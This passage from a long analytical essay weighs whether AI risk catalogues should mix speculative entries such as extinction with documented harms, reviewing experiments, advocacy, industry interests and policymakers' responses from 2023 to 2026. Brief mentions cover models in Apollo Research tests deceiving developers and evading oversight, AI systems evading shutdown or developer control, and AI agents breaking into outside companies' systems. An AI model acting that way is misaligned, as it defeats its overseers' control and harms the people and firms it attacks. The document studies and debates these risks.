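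Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, said the same letter's focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Her complaint is narrower because it concerns what regulators do, while Gebru and her co-authors were writing mainly about public discussion. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the philosopher Huw Price quotes in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Lennard (2026) renewed the claim in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, naming data centres and AI weapons as the neglected harms.

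The ideology claim is weaker against some entries than others. Longtermism can explain why somebody ranks extinction above every other harm, since extinction would also prevent all future lives. But a disaster that killed everyone in 2035 would kill people who are alive today, so a reader could want it on a list without holding any view about the distant future. The claim is stronger against an entry whose importance depends on the far future, such as the loss of lives that might have been lived on other planets.

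### Assumptions about technology

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the most detailed case for the fourth claim in *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic writing on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 items. Removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject left 81, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

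Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat AI and humans as competitors and use games such as chess and Go as measures of general ability. A considerable share refer to consciousness or sentience without explaining how a machine would acquire it. Almost none discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and political conditions. Bareis and colleagues also distrust numerical forecasts, which they think make a guess look objective and its author look like an expert.

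The most useful finding for a compiler is that material conditions are missing. An entry about an AI system that makes itself vastly more capable within days assumes that the system can get the computing power to do so. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few sceptics in the sample, argues that resource limits and the laws of physics would constrain such growth. Compilers who disagree can explain why in the entry, so that readers know which premise to check.

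Bareis and colleagues conclude more than their review supports. Reading 81 papers can show that the papers leave premises undefended, but not that the premises are false or that the predicted futures are "wishful worries", as Bareis and colleagues call them. They describe most patterns with words such as "many" and "a considerable proportion" rather than counts. They also left out preprints, which the MIT AI Risk Repository includes, so their criticisms may not apply equally to the sources that catalogues use.

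Assumptions can also enter through vocabulary. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, describes policy meetings where the shared terms come from people who regard artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) as inevitable, and where people who raise doubts apologise for sounding like sceptics. He calls the participants well-meaning and agrees that anticipating harm is important. But he worries that constant talk of AI being a few years from superhuman ability will lead people to trust today's fragile systems with tasks those systems cannot do.

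His evidence is his own experience of such meetings, but his point about words applies directly to catalogues. An entry called "AI deceives its supervisors" implies that the system has an intention. "The system gives false reports of its own actions" describes the same observation without specifying a cause.

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, explained how people can forget an assumption entirely. He was criticising ethicists who debated what nanotechnology would do to human nature. For example, someone says that if engineers ever connect brains to machines, the machines could read people's thoughts, so we need to protect mental privacy. The sentence goes from a bare possibility to a call for action, and by the end the listener is thinking about privacy law and has stopped asking whether anyone can build the device. Nordmann contrasted this with a warning that the Netherlands will be under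 water in a few decades if current warming trends continue. People who hear that warning still consider the assumption, asking whether the trends will continue and how to stop them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a failure requires a capability with a 5% chance of arriving by 2035, and that the failure would then have a 60% chance of happening. Its overall chance is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. A reader who overlooks the condition will put it at 60%, twenty times too high. This mistake is easy to make with catalogues because their entries are short. An author may take a page to explain the conditions under which an AI system could evade shutdown, and a compiler who needs a heading may write only "evading shutdown".

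Nordmann also drew a stronger conclusion, calling ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not squander on incredible futures. This is the distraction claim applied to ethicists. But a low probability alone is a poor reason to withhold concern. A 3% chance of a million deaths amounts to 30,000 expected deaths, far more than a failure that is certain to kill a hundred people. Armin Grunwald, another philosopher of technology, answered Nordmann with a compromise, arguing that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and don't present it as applied ethics.

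### Whether extinction stories reduce concern about present harms

The best test of the distraction claim so far is a set of three preregistered experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific between February and June 2024. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

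Each participant in a treatment group read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

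As intended, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen at the same time. The table gives the headlines' effect on those ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so the P values are corrected for multiple tests.

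| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
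| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, which suggests that, if anything, fear of one kind of AI risk increases fear of the other. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which is the effect critics predict, and its P value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third study did not reproduce this drop. The unadjusted P value in that study implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which makes a drop as large as 0.42 implausible for that sample.

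These results count against the claim that extinction stories make the public care less about present harms, but they don't settle the versions of it that Myers West and Nordmann had in mind. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people read five headlines, not the effect of years of coverage, and they didn't study budgets, legislative time or regulators' work. Even if people can worry about two things at once, a committee has limited time and has to postpone one bill to work on another.

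The experiments compared people who saw extinction headlines with people who saw no headlines, so they could not detect what readers lose when extinction coverage displaces other stories. A newspaper may, for example, drop a story about biased hiring software to make room for one about extinction. The experiments also did not test whether speculative entries make a risk taxonomy less credible, since no participant saw a taxonomy.

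Campaigners who want stronger safeguards also have reason to doubt that extinction stories dominate public concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that years of warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last overall.

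Because the method ranks themes against each other, one had to come last even if every message was persuasive. It also measures which messages people find compelling, not whether they later sign a petition or write to a politician. The pattern was less uniform than the abstract suggests, since existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Still, if extinction messages are this weak, they are unlikely to be displacing people's concerns about jobs and children.

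Events in September 2026 make the finding look dated in one respect, because they show that warnings of extinction can reach the public and lawmakers, at least for a few weeks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. According to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, one of his posts drew more than 172 million views, House Democrats demanded that Congress cancel a recess to pass AI rules, and a senator proposed making developers build a "kill switch" into their models. These warnings took time from present harms only if Congress would otherwise have spent that time on them, and it might well have been in recess instead.

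### What company interests explain

The charge that existential warnings serve AI companies comes in two opposing forms. One is that companies use the warnings to escape regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, makes this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He starts with the tobacco executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead talk about future catastrophe, which makes current harms seem small and suggests that only the people who build the technology can control it.

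Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an open letter's warning of extinction and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

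This order of events fits Kayser-Bril's explanation, but it also fits others. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, officials could have begun to worry about more powerful AI without prompting from the industry. Kayser-Bril can name the hotel where the tobacco executives met, but he has no record of a similar meeting for AI. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and used it than that they made a secret agreement.

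The other form of the charge is that companies use the warnings to obtain regulation. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* quotes Steve Eisman, an investor who profited from the 2008 financial crisis, as saying that AI companies have no lasting advantage over their rivals and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". Andrew Ng, the co-founder in the headline, also suspected a publicity campaign and feared that it would distract from practical safety engineering, so the distraction claim also comes from outside AI ethics.

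The companies' behaviour does not settle the matter. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slower pace of development, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have opposed a general slowdown. This split is evidence against a single industry-wide strategy. But Eisman could reply that he would expect it, because strict rules would protect the leading developers and reduce demand for chips. Sincere fear among the people closest to the most advanced models could also produce the same split.

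Critics of the industry also disagree about how to classify people. Bareis and colleagues count Marc Andreessen among those whose ties to the US vice-president helped bring existential risk into American policymaking, but Andreessen has dismissed such fears as unscientific. Appealing to people's interests explains little if the same explanation covers both those who spread a warning and those who ridicule it.

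Even proof of a selfish motive would not refute an entry. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the executives' reasons may be self-serving but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, which wrote *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), has campaigned against the use of AI in surveillance and warfare. Its director, Evan Greer, distrusts the industry's leaders but wants strict regulation that holds companies accountable for past harm and prevents future harm.

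### How interests shape a list

A compiler's motives matter more for which entries are chosen than for whether each entry is true. Suppose there are 60 well-supported failures, half about discrimination and labour and half about loss of control. One compiler lists 25 of the first kind and 5 of the second, and another does the reverse. Both lists contain only true entries, but a regulator who relies on the first will think that discrimination and labour make up 83% of the problem, while a regulator who relies on the second will think they make up 17%. Checking each entry would not reveal this bias, because it comes from what each compiler left out.

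Catalogues that cite one another can add a second distortion. If one paper proposes a failure, three catalogues copy it and a fifth document compiles the three, the failure appears in five places. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and each independent assessment in its favour doubles the odds. Five independent assessments would raise the probability to 78%, but five documents that all depend on one assessment should raise it only to 18%.

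Similarly, at least four of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed cite the same survey of AI experts, which gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. A reader who saw this date in all four might think that four research teams had reached it. Compilers can prevent this mistake by tracing each entry to its earliest source and counting independent sources instead of mentions. In the MIT Repository, the number of documents that mention a risk is a poor measure of how many people have examined it.

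### Signs of advocacy

Readers rarely know compilers' motives, but they can look at how a list was made. The most useful sign that a list is assessment rather than advocacy is a published rule for including entries, because it lets readers check whether the compilers left out something that qualified. The second is disclosure of funding and employment, and the third is recorded dissent, such as a note that two of five reviewers thought an entry implausible.

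An entry that makes its compilers' own proposals harder to defend suggests that they were not choosing entries only for effect, and it is the hardest such sign to fake. A group that wants to restrict openly available models could list the danger that restrictions will leave a few companies in control. A group that campaigns against toxic language could list the finding, which Laura Weidinger and colleagues reported in 2021, that methods for reducing toxic output can bias a model against marginalised groups.

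The signs apply to critics too. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared texts by people who warn of existential risk, people who want to speed up AI, and scholars who focus on present harms. They found that each group builds its own assumptions about risk into its account.

Bareis and colleagues do well on the first two signs. They publish their search terms, date and criteria, name the German research ministry as their funder and declare no competing interests. They do less well on the others. They report no disagreement among the three reviewers, and most of the dissenting papers they praise share their doubts. They also list questions for detecting weak arguments, such as whether authors have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI development. They apply these questions only to people who warn of existential risk, but could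 usefully apply them to their own assumption that resources spent on one future must come from another concern.

The DAIR statement gives no rule for choosing its three kinds of harm. It describes academics as largely dependent on Silicon Valley's money but doesn't mention its authors' own funding, and every harm it lists supports its call for regulation. It does concede that some of the letter's proposals were sound. These points don't make the list wrong, but the statement is an open call to action, not a survey of AI's harms.

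A taxonomy can also serve advocacy without including speculative entries. Trippenbach and colleagues worry about extinction, yet they recommend talking to the public about jobs and children because those subjects are more likely to create demand for regulation. A taxonomy built on their advice could contain only documented entries, chosen because they help a campaign. They do report that the message closest to their own fears performed worst, which is one sign of honest assessment.

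### Present and future harms on one list

Hoes and Gilardi respond to the dispute by arguing that people can take both kinds of harm seriously. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Their experiments support this argument about public concern, but extending it to money or staff requires further evidence, because a regulator with ten inspectors cannot send all ten to both problems.

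Defenders of speculative entries can also point out that their critics predict harms too. When Myers West criticised the 2023 letter, she warned that AI might put many creative workers out of work and that Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the American market, both of which were predictions at the time. A catalogue limited in March 2023 to documented failures would have left out some of the concerns she thought the letter ignored.

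The disagreement is therefore partly about what reasoning can justify a prediction. The AI Now Institute's *Press Archives* summarise an interview in which the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims of extinction. She points to risk assessment, an established field with its own rigorous standards and methods. Her position leaves room for a speculative entry that can meet those standards.

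A catalogue that covers both kinds of harm also brings together two groups of researchers who seldom discuss each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems reliable and under control. They used a language model to score each paper on how directly it engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' concerns.

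| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Substantially | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Substantially | Substantially | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Substantially | Little | 32 |

Few AI ethics or AI safety papers openly attack the other field, and most that do are ethics papers. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%). About 75% of ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics.

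The figure of 95.4% is easy to over-interpret because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, and a low score cannot show that an omission was deliberate. A paper on making image recognition work in fog, for example, has no particular reason to mention discrimination. The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed only moderately with the model (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements, so the higher figures do not come from an independent check. The study also left out funding, so it cannot show whether one field's growth reduces the other's funding.

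In their comparison of subjects, ethics papers deal largely with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers mostly try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. A rule excluding every speculative entry from a catalogue would therefore remove much more safety work than ethics work, and safety researchers could reasonably call it a form of advocacy.

The two fields also share concerns, including opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Both give little attention to a few dangers. Among the 163 papers that did more than disengage, the rarest theme, discussed in only six, was that individually safe AI systems can fail together, for example because they share a component. The earlier example of banks that share a faulty model is one such failure, and compilers who rely on only one field's literature could easily miss it.

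## Policymakers' scepticism about speculative risks

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the Science Committee in the US House of Representatives, three from each party, wrote to NIST about the quality of AI safety research. Six weeks earlier, President Biden had ordered the creation of an AI Safety Institute at NIST, which was to write technical guidance on AI risks and pay outside researchers to study them. The six wanted NIST to award the research money openly and on scientific merit, and asked for a briefing on how it would do so.

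The Science Committee leaders criticised the whole AI safety field. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, quotes their letter, which describes the field's findings as "often self-referential" and lacking the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism. They also saw "significant disagreement within the AI safety field of scope, taxonomies, and definitions". They objected to organisations that make speculative claims about AI's benefits or risks without evidence, or that rely on work that has not been peer reviewed. One example they cited was a report on AI and biological attacks by RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government.

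### Prediction or weak method

By including benefits, the six made clear that they were not singling out people who warn of danger. This doesn't show that they would accept a well-argued prediction, because a promised benefit is also a prediction. However, they wanted NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other federally funded scientists, and they warned that developing good tests of AI trustworthiness could take years and should not be rushed. A forecast can meet such standards if its author explains the reasoning and lets experts criticise it, so the six were mainly objecting to weak methods.

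The committee's later votes support this reading. In September 2024 it approved nine AI bills, according to Tech Policy Press. One would create a centre for research on AI robustness, resilience and safety. Another would direct NIST to catalogue and evaluate emerging practices for communicating the characteristics of AI systems, including their safety. Politicians who thought the subject was science fiction would have had little reason to vote for either.

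A rule about method can still be harder to meet for predictions than for documented harms. An entry on biased hiring software can cite audits of products that employers use, but for an entry on a future system that evades shutdown, the best available evidence may be an argument and some tests on weaker models.

The letter is also weak evidence that speculative claims damage a field's credibility. The six judged a whole field by its less careful work, as critics of mixed catalogues fear policymakers will. Yet they continued to support NIST's research, and nobody knows whether they would have supported it more strongly if the speculative claims had never appeared. NIST published its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, seven months later, but that doesn't show that the letter influenced it.

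Other groups soon used the complaint in their own arguments. Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cites the letter for the claim that AI safety tools, methods and claims about AI technologies "are contested and lack scientific validity". This claim is stronger than the press release's passages about poor quality. Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, used the complaint about the evidence for speculative risks to argue for a different research programme, focused on safety methods that protect people's rights.

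### How officials talk about catastrophe

People may be more candid in interviews than in public letters. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who dealt with AI or biotechnology between late 2019 and 2020. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the rest worked in civil society or the private sector. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years and how well governments were managing them.

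Nathan and Hyams call their first theme "scepticism". The interviewees doubted that existing institutions could cope with a global catastrophe, not that one could happen, so citing the theme as proof that officials dismiss speculative risks misreads it. A UN policy lead on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An interviewee who writes AI policy was unsure what the response would be to a big international crisis involving AI. Several thought that governments would improve their defences only after a disaster.

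Nathan and Hyams describe ambivalence among their interviewees about the "GCR brand", GCR being short for global catastrophic risk. One interviewee said that talk of "global catastrophic risk" scares senior leaders and that officials who work on reducing risk would see it as "too far out". This person suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as a better match for ideas that officials already use. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that within three to five years they could mention such work to a four-star general without being looked at like a "doomsday prepper".

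Both interviewees wanted the risk to get more attention, and the first proposed renaming it. If they were right, a speculative entry damages a taxonomy's credibility partly through its wording, and a compiler could avoid that part of the damage by choosing a different heading. But these are two people's impressions of how other officials react. Nathan and Hyams found their participants through trusted contacts and referrals, and they do not claim that the results apply to policymakers in general. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, so senior officials may have become more used to the subject since.

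Unfamiliar vocabulary causes trouble for ordinary risks too. The health security official said that a finance ministry has no standard definition of "preparedness" and will meet a funding request with pointed questions about what the term means and what return to expect. A leading AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation "in very general terms". An entry that names the sector and the decision the risk affects would probably fare better with these policymakers than one about AI in general, however strong the evidence for either.

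One interviewee described a senior congressional staffer who became convinced that part of the subject deserved more attention. The interviewee helped make a small change to the wording of a directive, which meant that a significant amount of money would go to ethics research. The interviewee said the member of Congress neither understood nor cared about the issue. A catalogue could likewise affect policy through one interested staffer, even if most politicians thought it far-fetched.

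### Stories and expert information

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a large field experiment that offers firmer evidence about what attracts legislators' attention. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information or, as the control, background on the think tank, and emphasised either economic and technological competition or ethical and social effects.

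Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, clicked on the link to register for a webinar about AI, or attended the webinar. Relative to the control message, expert information raised the engagement rate by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, but the researchers treat the two as equally effective. Ethical messages did as well as economic ones.

In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, where they give the effect of stories as 30%, Schiff and Schiff mention two examples of the stories, the growing competition between the United States and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The arrest would be a documented entry in a catalogue. The experiment therefore shows that a story about recorded events can attract as much attention as a fact sheet, but it did not test a story about something that has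 never happened.

A click also shows only that someone in the office, perhaps a junior member of staff, was curious, not that the legislator believed the message or later voted differently. The control email linked only to the think tank's website, so part of the difference in clicks may be due to how dull that link was.

There is some evidence that expert information can change what legislators think as well as what they open. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* reports that legislators' beliefs about the fiscal impact of policy proposals were inaccurate and biased at first. When legislators received expert research, their beliefs became more accurate and more closely related to their positions on the proposals. This is encouraging for compilers who add good evidence to their entries. It may apply poorly to speculative entries, because analysts can estimate the cost of a tax change from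 past budgets but have no similar record for a failure that has never occurred.

### ControlAI's briefings

The strongest evidence that politicians will listen to speculative warnings comes from a campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit that wants strict limits on the most powerful AI systems. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, it briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI's policy adviser Leticia García Martínez describes the meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

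One in three agreed to support the campaign publicly, acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would back such strong wording. García Martínez considers public support a better measure than praise because politicians are usually too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time.

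The figure of about a third comes from the campaign's own account and covers only politicians who accepted a meeting. García Martínez does not say how many declined or never replied. If ControlAI had contacted 350 politicians to arrange 70 meetings, for example, its 23 or so supporters would be about 7% of those contacted. There was also no comparison group that heard about AI but not about extinction. Still, support from a third of those it met strongly suggests that naming extinction does not always end the conversation.

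García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because politicians will ask how. She thinks an adviser at a campaign group lacks the authority to convince them alone. She instead shows them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies. Some politicians who read the names are surprised that the people building the technology signed.

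Naming the experts who endorse a claim makes it worth hearing but doesn't add to the evidence for it. If a catalogue did this for its entries, readers might mistake a list of supporters for a list of independent tests. Some politicians objected that company heads exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. García Martínez answers that scientists and former employees have given the same warning, in some cases at the risk of losing millions of dollars in shares.

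To explain how people could lose control of an AI system, she also cites an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Some models told to pursue a goal deceived their developers or evaded oversight to achieve it. She often mentions a newspaper report of the research too. In a catalogue, the experiment would support a demonstrated entry about scheming in tests, while human extinction would remain a speculative one. The campaign's success therefore suggests that a demonstrated failure can make it easier for politicians to take a related speculative one seriously. It doesn't show that they accept a speculative claim on argument alone.

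Many of the obstacles she met had nothing to do with standards of evidence. She estimates that 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any product that posed an unacceptable risk. A better evidence field would probably not change the minds of people who reject a warning for such reasons. They would need an explanation of how the failure gets past the safeguards they are counting on.

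### Official positions from 2024 to 2026

Governments' public statements over the same period show no steady trend towards belief in speculative risks or doubt about them. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, contrasted AI's demonstrable risks with its hypothetical ones and said he could not solve for everything. Later that month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. His veto message was less dismissive than his earlier remarks. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

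A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. Although he had been wary of hypothetical risks, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes one, a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or injuries or to a billion dollars of damage. The evidence had grown by then, but SB 53 also required much less of companies than SB 1047, so his two decisions are not enough to tell which change mattered.

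The federal government's tone changed more sharply. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety", but about opportunity. He also suggested that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Later that year the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) cite the speech and the new name as signs of a shift in American AI policy, which they think has become more contested between the parties.

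Concern about future harms persisted through the institute's change of name. In May 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which deals with competition from China, urged the Commerce Department to expand the institute's role so that the government could better predict and prepare for China's progress in AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. That December, Pannu (2025) advised a House subcommittee to let CAISI define the "narrow subset" of biological AI models that pose risks to society, and to fund tests that track the risks and benefits of AI in biology. This was a witness's advice, not official policy, but Congress was still hearing about the type of risk that the Science Committee's leaders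 had used as an example of weak evidence two years before.

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, spoke in Munich a few days after Vance's speech. García Martínez quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". His government also declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. No law has yet followed Kyle's remarks. An official update on AI policy on 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced models, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

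Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Two weeks earlier, according to Axios, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The accord is named after a technology far more capable than people, so its signatories were at least willing to be seen preparing for a speculative danger. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so they could express concern without binding themselves to act.

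### Evidence, incidents, party and economic interest

New evidence alone cannot explain these positions, because Vance and Kyle spoke within days of each other, shortly after the first International AI Safety Report came out. Kyle used the report to argue that danger could come from the models themselves, while Vance turned to a different subject.

Party affiliation does not fully explain policymakers' scepticism either. Leaders of both parties signed the Science Committee's letter, and both parties' leaders on the China committee wanted a larger AI Safety Institute. Newsom vetoed a bill written by a member of his own party.

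Economic interest fits more of the record, although it has pushed policymakers in both directions. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Vance wanted American companies to grow without heavy regulation. The China committee's leaders, however, used the same rivalry between nations to argue for more safety research. A letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee attacked RAND over its ties to large technology companies and its part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI. According to the letter, the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. The House letter had used RAND's work to illustrate a scientific problem, but the Senate letter objected to the organisation's interests, an objection that better evidence could not have answered.

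State legislators' views are easier to examine closely because their debates are on record. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. The researchers also studied the debates over AI laws in three states.

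| Law | Problem stressed in the debate | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Racial bias at first, then secrecy | Unanimous after an amendment |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of job interviews | Applicants' privacy and right to know | Both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment on hiring | Racial bias | A small block of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Party-line vote |
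| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several, including discrimination | Both parties |

Legislators tended to agree on broad or unfamiliar problems, such as software whose workings nobody can inspect. They split over bills mainly about racial discrimination, on which the parties already disagreed. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that vagueness can help start regulation but may make the resulting law harder to carry out.

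This complicates the advice to write precise, testable entries, because when an entry specifies who will suffer and in what setting, legislators may recall which side their party is on. A documented harm can therefore lose votes even if nobody doubts that it happened, while a vague future risk may keep both parties' support because neither has yet taken a position on it. However, the pattern comes from a handful of laws that passed, and the bills also differed in how much they demanded and which industries opposed them. Opaque algorithms are a present problem, so agreement about them is weak evidence of how legislators would vote on extinction.

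The Idaho debate also shows that whether a risk is called "speculative" depends heavily on who is describing it. Supporters of the bill argued that software for assessing defendants could introduce racial bias, which AI ethics researchers would class as a present harm. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, called it "a theoretical potential problem" and contrasted it with the real unfairness of the existing bail system, which the software would partly replace. The bill's supporters then dropped the requirement that the software be shown to be free from bias but kept the public's right to inspect it.

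Some legislators who had opposed the bill became interested after a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms to make decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. This documented failure made them take an anticipated one more seriously, even though the two systems did different jobs. Economic interest also played a part, since the software threatened the business of companies that insure bail, and a trade group for those companies took a central part in drafting the bill.

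The officials Nathan and Hyams interviewed had expected incidents to matter most. The accord of September 2026 fits that expectation because it followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. But Trump's remark about guardrails also came after those break-ins. The heads of AI companies issued public warnings between the break-ins and the accord, and the companies that signed it had reasons to prefer a voluntary agreement to a law. Incidents may have made some response necessary without determining how strong it would be.

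### The format of a catalogue

None of these episodes shows that a catalogue's format changed what an official did. The Science Committee's leaders complained about disagreement over taxonomies, but they did not ask for separate lists of recorded and expected failures. In Idaho the wording of a bill was decisive, and Nathan and Hyams's interviewees were discussing the name of a whole subject. Officials clearly respond to wording, but it is unknown whether they respond to how a list is arranged.

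Schiff and Schiff's method could provide an answer. Researchers could email a third of the state legislative offices a list of documented AI failures, another third the same list with speculative entries mixed in, and the rest a version with the speculative entries in a separate part. They would count how many offices in each group opened at least one documented entry. With 7,300 offices, each group would have about 2,430. If 5% of the offices with the documented list opened an entry, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3.4% in one of the other groups, at the usual 5% significance level. It could therefore detect a loss of credibility that drove away a third of the readers, but would probably miss one that drove away a tenth.

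## Engineers and the cost of false alarms

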